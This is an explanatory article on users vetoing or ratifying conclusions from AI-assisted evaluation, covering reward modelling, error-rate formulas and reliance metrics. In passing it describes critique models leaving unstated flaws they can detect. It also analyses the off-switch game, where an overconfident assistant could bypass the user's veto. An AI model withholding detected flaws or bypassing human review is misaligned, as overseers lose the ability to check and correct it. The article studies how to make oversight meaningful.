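# User veto and ratification of AI-assisted evaluation conclusions

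## Why the user is given the last word

AI-assisted evaluation means judging an AI system's output with the help of another AI, which may search for evidence, summarise, criticise or propose a verdict. Researchers took it up because they expected AI systems to produce work, such as long reports and large programs, that a person cannot confidently check alone. One safeguard is a user veto, in which the person whose intentions the work should serve accepts or rejects the proposed verdict. The verdict does not count until then.

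Suppose the owner of a small hotel asks an AI system how to replace the building's gas heating. The system returns a 120-page report with cost tables and several hundred references. She knows her hotel well but almost nothing about heating engineering, and she has one evening to evaluate the report. So she passes it to a second AI, the *assistant*, which opens the references, recalculates the tables and gives her a two-page review. The review lists four weak points and concludes that the report is accurate and answers her question. Here, *conclusion* means any verdict, score or preference that an assisted evaluation proposes.

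If the user accepts the conclusion, that is *ratification*, and the conclusion counts from then on. She may sign a contract based on it, or a developer may use her approval as training data. If she rejects it, that is a *veto*, and what happens next depends on the *fallback*: the verdict flips, the item drops out, or someone judges the report again. Her *unassisted judgement* is what she would have concluded from the report without AI help.

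### Reward modelling and its recursive form

Unlike a game, a report on heating has no built-in score, and its quality depends on what the person who asked for it had in mind. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) started from this difficulty in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. To create AI agents that behave as the user intends, they proposed learning the user's intentions from feedback. The user reacts to what the agent does, and a *reward model* learns from these reactions to score the agent's behaviour. The agent trains by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with those scores as its reward. Both processes run at the same time, so new feedback can correct the reward model when the agent finds a loophole in it. With language models, the feedback is often a simple comparison. Leike explained to 80,000 Hours that a person sees several samples and says which one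 they prefer.

The user only has to tell good outcomes from bad ones. She doesn't have to comment on every action or know which choices made a result good, because the learning algorithm determines that. As Leike and colleagues acknowledge, the method therefore assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

Some tasks are too hard for a person even to evaluate without help. Leike and colleagues give the examples of machine code and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects may take years to appear. They propose *recursive reward modelling*. The user first trains an agent, $A_1$, from her own feedback on a task she can judge by herself. $A_1$ then helps her evaluate the work of a more capable agent, $A_2$. In general, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the user evaluate agent $A_k$, for example by fetching background information,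 summarising large amounts of data, or solving a sub-problem she gives it. This works only if the helper's task is simpler and narrower than the evaluated agent's.

Their main example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Giving feedback on novels takes a long time, because the user would have to read each one to the end. An assistant could summarise the plot, check spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so the user can train the assistant on them by ordinary reward modelling. A second example, closer to the hotel owner's situation, is an agent that writes a research paper while another agent reviews whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the text reflects their results.

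Leike and colleagues also put the scheme in logical terms. Plain reward modelling resembles the formula $\exists x.\,\varphi(x)$, where the agent proposes a behaviour $x$ and the user checks whether $\varphi$ holds, meaning that the behaviour is good. One level up, the formula becomes $\exists x\,\forall y.\,\varphi(x,y)$. Agent $A_2$ proposes $x$ (the heating report), $A_1$ responds with assistance $y$ (the review), and the user judges the report with the review's help. She also judges the review against the report, and $A_1$ learns from this to write better reviews. Deeper recursion adds further alternating quantifiers and so reaches harder problems, but the user still supplies $\varphi$ at every depth.

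Leike and colleagues write, however, that the user does less of the evaluation as $k$ grows. Her contribution becomes coarser and more abstract, and she leaves more details "to be filled in" by automated systems once she trusts them. They warn that if this division of work leaves some aspect of the outcome unassessed, the new agent may push that aspect in an arbitrary direction. For example, if the hotel owner's assistant checks costs and citations but never noise, a noisy system could pass the review. They suggest that one agent might propose how to split up the evaluation while another looks for omissions, but they leave open whether errors accumulate from step to step.

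### What the plan leaves for the user to do

Leike moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in early 2021 and took the idea with him. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes an early trial, which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) report in full in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to criticise short summaries and gave paid labellers eight machine-written critiques of each one, while a control group worked without help. The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws in summaries written by a model. When a person had written a summary to mislead, labellers caught the intended flaw in 45% of attempts with assistance and 27% without. Judging such a summary takes about ten minutes, so the trial showed that critiques help on a job people can already do. The result was less clear in a harder test, where people had to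 tell working code from faulty code without running it. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described the evidence that a critic model made them more accurate as a "resounding 'maybe'", because average accuracy rose by too little to rule out chance.

In 2022, OpenAI wanted to go well beyond critiques and build assistants that people could trust with all the cognitive labour of evaluation, so that humans could focus on communicating their preferences. Later that year, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) named recursive reward modelling as the basis of the company's main direction. In episode 24 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2023), Leike said he pictured AI doing 99% or 99.9% of the work of alignment research and people doing the rest. He added that humans should always stay in the loop somehow, even once they can no longer really understand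 everything the systems do.

The assistant has read the report, opened the references, redone the arithmetic and drafted the verdict, but only the hotel owner can confirm that this is what she wanted. Ratifying the verdict takes little time but may still be difficult. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, conceded that expressing a preference is very hard in a complex setting, because a person has to understand what is going on before they can prefer anything. The owner may want both to keep running costs low and to stay open in March, and discover only on page 90 that the cheapest option closes the hotel for six weeks.

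A yes-or-no answer can be as hard to check as it is to find. For this reason, Leike and colleagues exempt yes-or-no questions from their assumption that evaluating is easier than producing. "The report is sound" answers such a question. They suggest that the user also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. An owner who sees only the last line of the review has to trust it or do the work herself.

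In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike asks that people always be able to reach the ground truth through their own judgements, by evaluating each piece of assistance separately and then using it to evaluate the larger task. For the owner, this would mean picking one of the four weak points and tracing it to its source. The veto is worth more if the owner can do this than if they can judge only the summary.

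### Reasons for a veto, and a worry about it

The simplest reason to give the user a veto is that her intentions are the target. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, describes human preferences as a "slice" of the data on which humans are "definitionally more accurate" than any AI. In an online discussion of the study, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues explained that if no human would endorse an action even under the best conditions, the action does not accord with human values, whatever a model predicts. They did not mean that people report their values reliably, since people are hurried and inconsistent.

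A commenter there objected that people reviewing an AI's proposal are a physical system like any other, so an AI good enough at prediction could work out what they would say and use that as its feedback. The actual meeting would then be unnecessary, and might even do harm, because a real reviewer is open to manipulation in ways that a predicted one is not. Bridgers and colleagues replied that some human input is needed to test whether the predictions are accurate, and that the testing cannot stop for good because values change. This is a sound argument against abolishing the veto but a weaker one against using it rarely, and they accept that human input could become more limited once an evaluation had shown the predictions to be accurate.

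A veto also matters because the assistant can be wrong. OpenAI warned in 2022 that AI assistance may amplify even subtle inconsistencies, biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models could detect flaws in an answer that they did not state in their critiques, and saw no clear trend of larger models closing this gap. A review that lists four weak points may therefore omit a fifth that the model could have flagged. The problem gets worse further up the recursion because, as Leike observed, the assistant then performs tasks that the user cannot evaluate directly, and it is hard to know when to trust it.

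The user can sometimes veto well without knowing the right answer. In a 2022 essay, Leike imagines an AI that writes code relying on a number being prime, without evidence that it is. The assistant points out the missing evidence, and the people in charge throw the code away whether or not the number is prime. They lose some good code this way, but they protect themselves from a deceptive system. The hotel owner could likewise reject any cost figure that the assistant cannot trace to a source.

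The user also has the last word so that a person answers for the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a condition called tracing, under which one must be able to trace a system's behaviour to a human who understood it and could influence it. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a system for allocating humanitarian aid that applies this idea. The system ranks households and queues them for human review, but it may not reject anyone on its own. A person makes the final decision and can be asked to explain it. If the hotel owner's new heating fails in January, the bank will want someone to explain why, and the assistant is poorly suited to that role.

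Tracing requires understanding, but a signature does not prove that the signer understood the report. Suppose the owner clicks "accept" without opening it. Her click adds no information to the assistant's verdict, yet the bank and the installer now believe she has checked the figures, and either may skip a check it would otherwise have made. If the verdict was wrong, she gets the blame. When users *rubber-stamp* conclusions, accepting them almost regardless of whether they are right, their veto can leave everyone worse off than an honest label reading "no human has checked this", because it lends authority to a conclusion that nobody examined.

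A common worry among people who favour human oversight is that reviewers will defer to the machine. *READY or Not* (2026), a work on deploying AI agents in businesses, separates meaningful human agency from nominal human presence and names over-reliance as a central failure of human review. Over-reliance here means following the assistant where it is wrong and the person alone would have done better. *AllotNet* gives a human the last word but does not treat human oversight as a guarantee. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists conditions for a meaningful override. Reviewers must know that they may override the system, have trained on cases known to be wrong, and see the system's confidence and limits when they decide. Overruling it must not hurt their careers where the organisation measures throughput. Most of these conditions depend on the organisation and cannot be met by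 changing the "reject" button.

### Facts, wishes and who is judging

The assistant concluded that the heating report is accurate and that it answers the question the hotel owner asked. The second claim is partly about what she wants. The first is factual, and she has no special authority on it, because anyone can check the tariffs, product sheets and arithmetic behind it. She may well be a worse judge of facts than the assistant. When Jain and colleagues had people and an AI rate the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, people working alone were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. An owner who overrules such a system on a hunch about heat pumps will usually make the evaluation less accurate.

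Her judgment counts more than anyone else's on the second claim. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, teaching material on learning from human feedback, says that developers use preferences "when there is no right answer", such as when judging which poem is better or which tone is kinder. Whether lower bills are worth six weeks of closure is a question of this kind. She can be confused about it, but an expert's disagreement does not show that she is wrong. Because a single "accept" button covers both claims, her click does not show whether she has confirmed a wish, vouched for a fact, or done neither.

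It also matters whether the final verdict comes from the *original user* or a *hired rater*. The original user is the person whose intentions the system was meant to serve. A hired rater is paid to judge the output, following instructions, on behalf of a user they may never meet. Leike and colleagues wrote about aligning one agent to one user and set aside whose preferences should count. Experiments mostly use people other than the original user. Saunders and colleagues employed labellers, and Jain and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform for research participants.

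Substituting a hired rater for the user loses little when the conclusion is factual, since a tariff is the same number whoever looks it up, but a rater judging what the user wants is guessing, much as the assistant is. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) separates the person whose view is being judged from the outsiders judging it. People labelled the emotions in online posts they had written. Six outsiders then labelled each post, as did language models. Three of the outsiders shared the writer's age group, gender and racial group, and three differed on at least two of these. The study scored every outsider and model by agreement with the writer. An experiment on vetoes over conclusions about the user's wishes needs the same standard, with the original user's own answer as the reference, because a high score would otherwise show only that a hired rater and an assistant made the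 same guess.

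## What a veto adds, and how to measure it

Whether a veto makes an evaluation more accurate depends on how often the assistant is wrong, how many of its wrong conclusions the user rejects, how many of its right ones she rejects, and what happens after a rejection. For factual conclusions, which have a right answer, a short formula combines these factors.

### From the verdict on the screen to the record

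Suppose the assistant splits its review of the heating report into 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts, one for each figure in the cost tables. A typical verdict is "matches the source", and the hotel owner goes through them one at a time.

The errors an owner can catch depend on what she is shown. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. The cues must be accessible and arrive in time, and the person must be able to notice them. A bare "matches the source" gives the owner no such cue. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe a tool they built to help the Superior Court of Los Angeles check requests for default judgment, which a creditor can win when the person sued never responds. For each legal requirement, the tool shows the reviewer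 the assistant's verdict, a short explanation, quotations from the case file and a link to the original page.

The user then accepts or rejects the verdict. Some systems also let her edit it or abstain. Editing lets her propose a conclusion that the assistant did not offer, and the change shows which part she disagreed with. Abstaining spares her from approving something she cannot judge, but the designers have to decide how to count an abstention. Jain and colleagues offered their raters the answer "Can't confidently assess", asked them to avoid it where possible, and scored it as wrong. In their trial of the court tool, Worledge and colleagues gave participants ten minutes per case. The software then marked every unanswered requirement as satisfied, so participants who ran out of time approved the rest of the case whether or not they had read it.

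A veto triggers the fallback. Measuring whether the veto helped requires a record of the verdict as the user saw it, her choice, the result of the fallback and, eventually, the right answer. Worledge and colleagues also logged the time spent on each requirement and the participant's confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Such logs are weak evidence of checking. One of the 12 regular users of generative AI interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that even a long exchange can be mindless if the person mostly types "yes", "no" or "fix this".

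### How much error a veto removes

Let $e$ be the share of the assistant's verdicts that are wrong. The *catch rate* $c$ is the share of wrong verdicts that the user vetoes, and the *false-veto rate* $f$ is the share of right verdicts that she vetoes. A yes-or-no verdict has only one alternative, so the simplest fallback is to reverse it. Wrong verdicts that she accepts stay wrong, and they make up $e(1-c)$ of the total. Right verdicts that she vetoes become wrong, which adds $(1-e)f$. The final error rate is therefore

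$$E_{\text{reverse}} = e(1-c) + (1-e)f.$$

This is lower than $e$ only if $ec > (1-e)f$, so reversal improves accuracy only if more than half of the user's vetoes are justified.

Suppose the owner catches a share $c$ = 30% of wrong verdicts and vetoes a share $f$ = 2% of right ones. If 10% of the assistant's 1,000 verdicts are wrong, she catches 30 of the 100 wrong ones and wrongly vetoes 18 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 88 errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8.8%. If a better assistant gets only 2% wrong, she catches 6 of its 20 errors but wrongly vetoes about 20 of its 980 right verdicts, and the error rate rises from 2% to 3.4%. She is as careful as before, but there are too few errors for her catches to offset her mistakes. Her veto lowers the error rate only if the assistant's own error rate $e$ is above $f/(c+f)$, which is 6.25% here. With the better assistant, the error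 rate may rise even further than 3.4%, since people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

If the vetoed verdicts are thrown out instead, only the accepted ones count. Their error rate is

$$E_{\text{discard}} = \frac{e(1-c)}{e(1-c) + (1-e)(1-f)},$$

which is lower than $e$ whenever $c > f$. The user then only has to be more likely to veto a wrong verdict than a right one. With the same owner, the error rate among the verdicts she keeps is 7.4% when the assistant gets 10% wrong, and 1.4% when it gets 2% wrong. She improves the result with both assistants.

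Someone can also judge the vetoed items again. If that person misjudges a share $r$ of them, the final error rate is $e(1-c) + r\,[ec + (1-e)f]$. The table uses $r = 10\%$.

| What happens after a veto | Error rate if the assistant gets 10% wrong | Error rate if the assistant gets 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No veto available | 10% | 2% |
| The verdict is reversed | 8.8% | 3.4% |
| The item is discarded | 7.4% of those kept | 1.4% of those kept |
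| Someone judges it again | 7.5% | 1.7% |

The same vetoes can therefore help or harm, depending on the fallback. With the better assistant, about three-quarters of the user's vetoes reject correct conclusions. Reversing those conclusions makes all of them wrong, while a second judge can restore most of them.

Discarding verdicts has drawbacks that the error rate doesn't measure. With the better assistant, the owner would throw away about 26 verdicts, of which 20 were right. This hardly matters to a developer who is collecting training data and has plenty, although the remaining data may contain too few of the difficult items that people tend to reject. But the owner needs a figure for the cost of the pipework, and a blank cell does not help her. Reversing a verdict works only when it has two possible values. If the assistant scores the report 7 out of 10 and she rejects the score, the right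 score is still unknown.

The formula also counts every error equally. Suppose a wrong "matches the source" verdict could lead the owner into a bad contract, while a wrongly rejected figure only means a phone call. If a missed error is $L$ times as bad as a false veto, reversal is worthwhile when $L\,ec > (1-e)f$. With the better assistant, this happens once $L$ exceeds about 3.3, so a veto can be worth having even if it makes the verdicts less accurate on average.

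Using people where the assistant is most often wrong also helps. Jain and colleagues took the 280 sentences on which their AI rater was least confident. The AI was right on 60.5% of them, while the majority vote of several human raters was right on 71.3%. Replacing the AI's verdicts with the human votes on these sentences alone raised accuracy across all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%. Replacing every AI verdict would have lowered accuracy to 80.6%. The raters didn't see the AI's verdicts, so the result shows the value of independent human judgement on hard items. People who have already read the verdict may do worse.

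Measured catch rates can be modest. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants overrode wrong AI advice in 40.0% of cases when it came without an explanation and in 37.7% when it came with one. If an assistant gets 10% of its verdicts wrong and the user catches 40% of these, reversing the verdicts she vetoes lowers the error rate only if she vetoes fewer than 4.4% of the correct ones.

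### Proposals that only have to beat the fallback

So far, the assistant has made mistakes but has had no stake in the outcome. A model from political economy shows what a veto is worth when the proposer does have a stake. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) examines local referendums on public spending. An official, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget, and the voters can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback fixed by law takes effect. The setter wants the largest budget that will pass, though not necessarily for cynical reasons. Romer and Rosenthal mention a school superintendent who sincerely believes that more spending on schools is good for the community.

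In a simple example, one voter's ideal outcome is at 0 on a line of possible outcomes, the fallback is at 10, and she cares only about the distance from her ideal. She will accept any proposal between −10 and 10, because all of them are closer to 0 than the fallback is. A setter who wants 9 can get it by proposing it. If the fallback were at 2, she would reject everything outside the range from −2 to 2, and the setter could get no more than 2. The worse fallback makes her accept much worse proposals, even though her preferences and her right of veto are the same in both cases.

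For the hotel owner, 0 might be the heating plan she would choose if she understood all the options, and 10 might be a winter with the old boiler, which is about to fail. An assistant supplied by a heating installer recommends an expensive system at 9. She accepts because rejecting it would leave her with the boiler. Her ratification shows only that she prefers the system to the boiler, and a developer who recorded it as evidence that she wanted the system would be badly wrong.

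Romer and Rosenthal prove that the worse the fallback is for voters, the larger the budget the setter can get approved. They also reach a result they call "seemingly perverse": most voters may be better off if the setter can impose some tax without asking them. If every tax needs approval, a "no" vote may leave the community with no schools at all, and voters will accept an inflated budget to avoid this. If the setter can raise a modest tax without a vote, a "no" still leaves them with modest schools, so they can reject more of the setter's proposals. Similarly, the owner could strengthen her veto by arranging a temporary boiler before she reads the review. She could also gain by being able to edit the proposal or ask a second assistant for another, since the setter's power depends on being the only one who can make proposals.

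The model assumes that voters know exactly what they are voting on. Lupia (1992) dropped this assumption and found conditions under which any voter uncertainty, combined with a single setter, leaves voters to choose between the status quo and the setter's favourite policy. Neither has to be close to what any voter wants. Similarly, if the owner can't tell a plan at 3 from a plan at 9, the assistant's supplier has little reason to offer her the plan at 3.

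Allowing further proposals does not necessarily solve the problem either. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a setter who makes proposals one after another, each tailored to the result of the previous votes. If preferences meet a condition that holds in many realistic settings, the setter gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default. The result concerns legislatures, where a setter can win over different majorities at different steps. A single user would be harder to steer this way, because she would have to prefer each new proposal to the one before. A panel of users who vote on conclusions could be easier to steer than a single user.

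These models describe a setter who wants something that the voters do not. The warning applies to an assistant when the company that runs it, or the way it was trained, favours some conclusions over others, but not when its errors are random.

### When it pays to defer to a person

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the opposite assumption, that the machine is trying to serve the person, and examines when such a machine has a reason to let a human stop it. In the game, a robot R can take an action whose value to the human H is $U_a$, which R does not know exactly. R can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait while H decides whether to allow it.

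If H allows the action exactly when it is good for her, waiting is never worse than the other options, because R carries out the good actions and H stops the bad ones. Waiting is strictly better if R thinks the action could be either good or bad. The veto is valuable because H's choice gives R information about what she wants.

Suppose R thinks there is a 75% chance that the action is worth +4 to H and a 25% chance that it is worth −8. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.75 \times 4 - 0.25 \times 8 = 1$. If R waits for a human who always chooses well, the bad case contributes nothing and the expected value is 3. If H is the hotel owner, who stops 30% of bad actions and 2% of good ones, the expected value is $3 \times 0.98 - 2 \times 0.70 = 1.54$, so waiting is still better. If H decides by tossing a coin, it is $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$, and R would do better to act without asking. In this example,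 waiting is better than acting at once when $2c > 3f$, which is the earlier condition for a useful reversal with the stakes included.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version for the case in which R's belief about $U_a$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. R's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}^H] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi^H$ is the probability that H allows the action, and $\dot{\pi}^H$ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better for her. $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that she overrides R's best guess. The first term is large when R is very uncertain and H's choices follow her interests closely. The second is what R would expect to lose if she intervened at random. Deferring helps when the first term is larger, and it cannot help if H is, on average, no more likely to allow good actions than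 bad ones.

Their example of a useless veto is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has a clear task, and the toddler cannot judge how well it is driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) draws the same lesson: a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off if it is too certain of what she wants and knows that she is irrational.

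An assistant that is confident in its arithmetic could use this reasoning to bypass the owner on tariffs but still consult her about closing the hotel, where it knows less about what she wants. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that an agent with too much confidence in its own estimates will be difficult to correct. The assistants that most need a veto may therefore see the least reason for one, which is a reason to let someone other than the assistant decide when the user has a veto. Their model also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision. If it can also learn this from her past bookings, for example, it may have less reason to wait.

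### What a low veto rate can hide

Both models depend on how closely the user's choices track what is right or good for her. A company that runs a review system may try to judge this from its logs, where the easiest number to find is the share of conclusions that users veto. In terms of the earlier quantities, the veto rate is

$$v = ec + (1-e)f.$$

The veto rate alone cannot show how often the assistant is wrong, what share of its errors the owner catches, or how often she vetoes right verdicts. Suppose she vetoes 3% of verdicts and never vetoes a right one. If the assistant is wrong 3% of the time, she catches every error, and none remain after reversal. If it is wrong 30% of the time, she catches one error in ten, and 27% of the verdicts are still wrong after reversal. A 3% veto rate could also come from an assistant that is always right and an owner who sometimes vetoes right verdicts.

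The Los Angeles court shows how a veto rate can look without an assistant. Worledge and colleagues examined a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment and found that the court had rejected none of them on the requirements the researchers checked. Their own review found that 6 of the 92 had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, which the veto rate alone would not have revealed. The court's attorneys had about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements, whereas the researchers' trained assistants took 14.1 minutes on average. Because only six requests had such defects, the court's true catch rate could still be as high as 39% (the upper end of a 95% interval).

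A veto rate is more informative with an independent estimate of the assistant's error rate. Since $ec$ cannot exceed $v$, the catch rate $c$ is at most $v/e$. The AI rater that Jain and colleagues used was wrong about 12.3% of sentences. A user who vetoed 3% of such an assistant's verdicts could catch at most 24% of its errors, and fewer if some of her vetoes were mistaken. This bound can reveal rubber-stamping but cannot rule it out, since a user who vetoed 12% of the verdicts at random would pass the test.

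### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to give the user some conclusions known to be wrong. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, has steps that also suit a test of the user. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and introduces one known change. The tester then compares a neutral condition with an explicit request for an audit, and records the time and the conditions of access. In the hotel owner's case, a tester could take a verified figure for the heat pump's power use, change it, and attach the verdict "matches the source". The tester must remove the planted items afterwards so nobody acts on them.

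If the owner vetoes 35 of 50 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. That is precise enough to tell her apart from a user who catches 10%. But a user who vetoed everything would score 100%, so the test must also include verdicts that are known to be right. If she vetoes 1 of 50 of these, her estimated false-veto rate is 2%, with an interval of about 0.4% to 10.5%. With a catch rate of 70% and an assistant that gets 10% of verdicts wrong, reversing the verdicts she vetoes helps only if she vetoes fewer than 7.8% of the right ones. The interval includes that limit, so 50 right verdicts are too few to tell whether her veto is an improvement. With an assistant that gets only 2% wrong, the limit is 1.4%, and a tester would need many hundreds of right verdicts to tell.

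Measuring both rates also shows whether a user is bad at spotting errors or just reluctant to veto. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate sensitivity, the ability to tell right from wrong, from the amount of evidence a person needs before deciding. In the simplest version of the theory, sensitivity is $d' = z(c) - z(f)$, where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The owner who catches 30% of errors and vetoes 2% of right verdicts has a $d'$ of about 1.5. If someone told her to be more critical, she might veto more readily with the same sensitivity. She could then catch 60% of errors but would also veto about 10% of right verdicts. If the assistant gets 10% of verdicts wrong, reversing every vetoed verdict would raise the error rate to about 13%. Discarding the vetoed items instead would remove 15% of all items and lower the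 error rate among the rest to 4.7%.

Planted errors show only how well users catch the kinds of errors someone thought to plant. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code was correct, in others it had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks, and in the rest it had a visible defect that made the checks fail. Participants readily identified the visible defects but often missed the silent ones while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. Participants' catch rate would have been much higher on a test made up of visible defects than on one made up of silent defects.

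Real errors may be harder to find than either kind. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that mistakes in AI-generated research are likely to differ from human mistakes, so reviewers may not recognise them. Training on human feedback also favours work that looks correct to human judges, so the errors that remain are the ones those judges overlook. A planted error, such as 4.2 changed to 2.4, has not been filtered in this way. A high catch rate on planted errors is therefore best read as an optimistic estimate of the catch rate on real ones. A low rate is a clear warning, because a user who misses simple mistakes will probably miss subtle ones too.

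One remedy is to audit a sample of real conclusions, as Worledge and colleagues did, but this is slow and people may dispute the right answers. Two assessors sometimes disagreed about whether a requirement had been met, so Worledge and colleagues had three people assess each case and took the majority view. When a conclusion is about what the user wants, a tester may have no independent answer to plant or check against.

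### Comparison with unassisted judgement

A catch rate does not show whether the user would have done better alone. To find out, researchers compare people who see the assistant's conclusions with people who do not. Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students to review debt cases and randomly assigned them to work with or without an assistant. On average across requirements, the assisted group was 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took about a quarter less time. The researchers also counted how often assisted reviewers followed the assistant when it was wrong and unassisted reviewers got the answer right. This over-reliance affected a few cases per requirement, but assisted reviewers still caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

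The gain over unassisted work combines the effect of the assistant's evidence and verdict with the effect of the user's corrections. Measuring what the veto adds therefore requires comparing the final decisions with those of the assistant alone. On whether the date of the last payment was documented and the claim was still in time, unassisted students were right in 78% of cases, the assistant alone in 87% and assisted students in 88%. On whether the amounts in two court documents agreed, unassisted students were right in 90% of cases, the assistant alone in 93% and assisted students in 91%. Almost all of the improvement on the payment date came from the assistant. Human review may have added one point on that requirement and lost two on the other, although gaps this small could easily be chance.

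The comparison also depends on who the unassisted people are and when the researchers test them. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of raters again after more practice, unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, so a baseline from the earlier round would have made any assistant look better than it was. The law students had ten minutes per case and a checklist, and they rejected more defective requests than the court had. A comparison between groups also can't show what a particular person would have concluded about a particular item on her own, because she can't judge it afresh after seeing the verdict. Jain and colleagues note another weakness in their measure of over-reliance, which sorted items by whether the assistant's final verdict was correct. A wrong verdict can come with useful evidence, and a correct one can come with faulty reasoning.

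### Two reliance ratios

Another method records the user's answer, then shows her the assistant's and lets her change hers. Jain and colleagues point to two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 for such data. Both use only the cases where the user and the assistant disagree at first.

*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) measures how often a user switches to the AI's answer when her own was wrong and the AI's was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) measures how often she keeps her own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. A user who accepts everything scores 100% on RAIR and 0% on RSR, and one who ignores the AI scores the reverse. To score high on both, a user has to tell good advice from bad.

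Researchers need both ratios because a change in design can raise one while lowering the other, which an average of the two could hide. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that people were more willing to take correct advice when explanations included examples than when explanations only pointed to features of the case. But people who saw examples were also less likely to stick to their own correct answers than people who received no explanation.

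The ratios alone do not show whether the veto improves the final result, since that also depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. Suppose the hotel owner and the assistant disagree on 60 verdicts. The assistant is right on 40 of them, and she switches to its answer on 28 of those, which gives a RAIR of 70%. She is right on the other 20 and keeps her own answer on 8, which gives an RSR of 40%. She ends up with 36 right answers, compared with 20 if she had worked alone and 40 if she had accepted every verdict. The assistant helped her a great deal, but her veto made the result slightly worse.

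The ratios also leave out every case where she and the assistant agree from the start, including those where both are wrong. Asking for her answer first may change her behaviour, so the results may not carry over to a system that shows the verdict straight away. She must also be able to form an answer without the assistant. The owner can do this for a single tariff, but probably not for a 120-page report, where she would need the assistant most.

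*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and found no agreed metric. Twenty of the studies used a sequence of decisions like the one above, and 20 tested novices, so the review offers little evidence about experts or about users judging work meant for them. Guo et al. (2024) object to sorting each decision into appropriate or inappropriate reliance. A person may follow wrong advice because she misjudged how likely it was to be right, or because she judged this correctly but applied a poor rule for when to follow advice. She may also value the outcomes differently from the researchers. If the owner accepts a verdict with a 95% chance of being right, and checking it would take her a day, she has made a sensible decision even if the verdict turns out to be wrong.

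## Deference to a verdict already seen

The hotel owner reads a verdict before she decides whether to veto it, and reading it affects her judgement. Suppose she would have guessed that a heat pump pays for itself in 14 years, and the assistant's figure is 8. She will probably settle somewhere in between. When she opens the references, she is likely to look for passages that support 8 and skim the ones that don't. If she is still unsure at the end of the evening, she can accept the verdict with one click, but to veto it she has to find a reason, phone the installer and lose another evening.

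### Anchoring, confirmation bias and automation bias

The move from 14 towards 8 is *anchoring*, in which a value seen first shifts a later judgement towards it. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an arbitrary number can have this effect. The selective reading of the references is *confirmation bias*, a tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, wherever the belief came from.

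*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to contrary evidence. It may lead the owner to adopt a wrong verdict (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the assistant didn't flag it (an omission error). A veto doesn't protect her against omission errors, because there is no verdict on the missed problem for her to reject.

Anchoring, confirmation bias and automation bias overlap, and some researchers treat anchoring on a machine's advice as a form of automation bias. But their effects differ. Anchoring shifts people's estimates partway towards a number they have seen, while confirmation bias affects what evidence they look for and how they weigh it. To isolate automation bias, an experimenter can show two groups the same verdict and tell only one that it came from an AI. The distinction matters in practice because hiding the AI label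 would not reduce anchoring.

### When following the assistant is reasonable

Agreeing with the assistant is often the right choice. Suppose the owner alone is right about a share $a$ of yes-or-no questions, the assistant is right about a share $q$, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the assistant is right is

$$\frac{q(1-a)}{q(1-a) + a(1-q)}.$$

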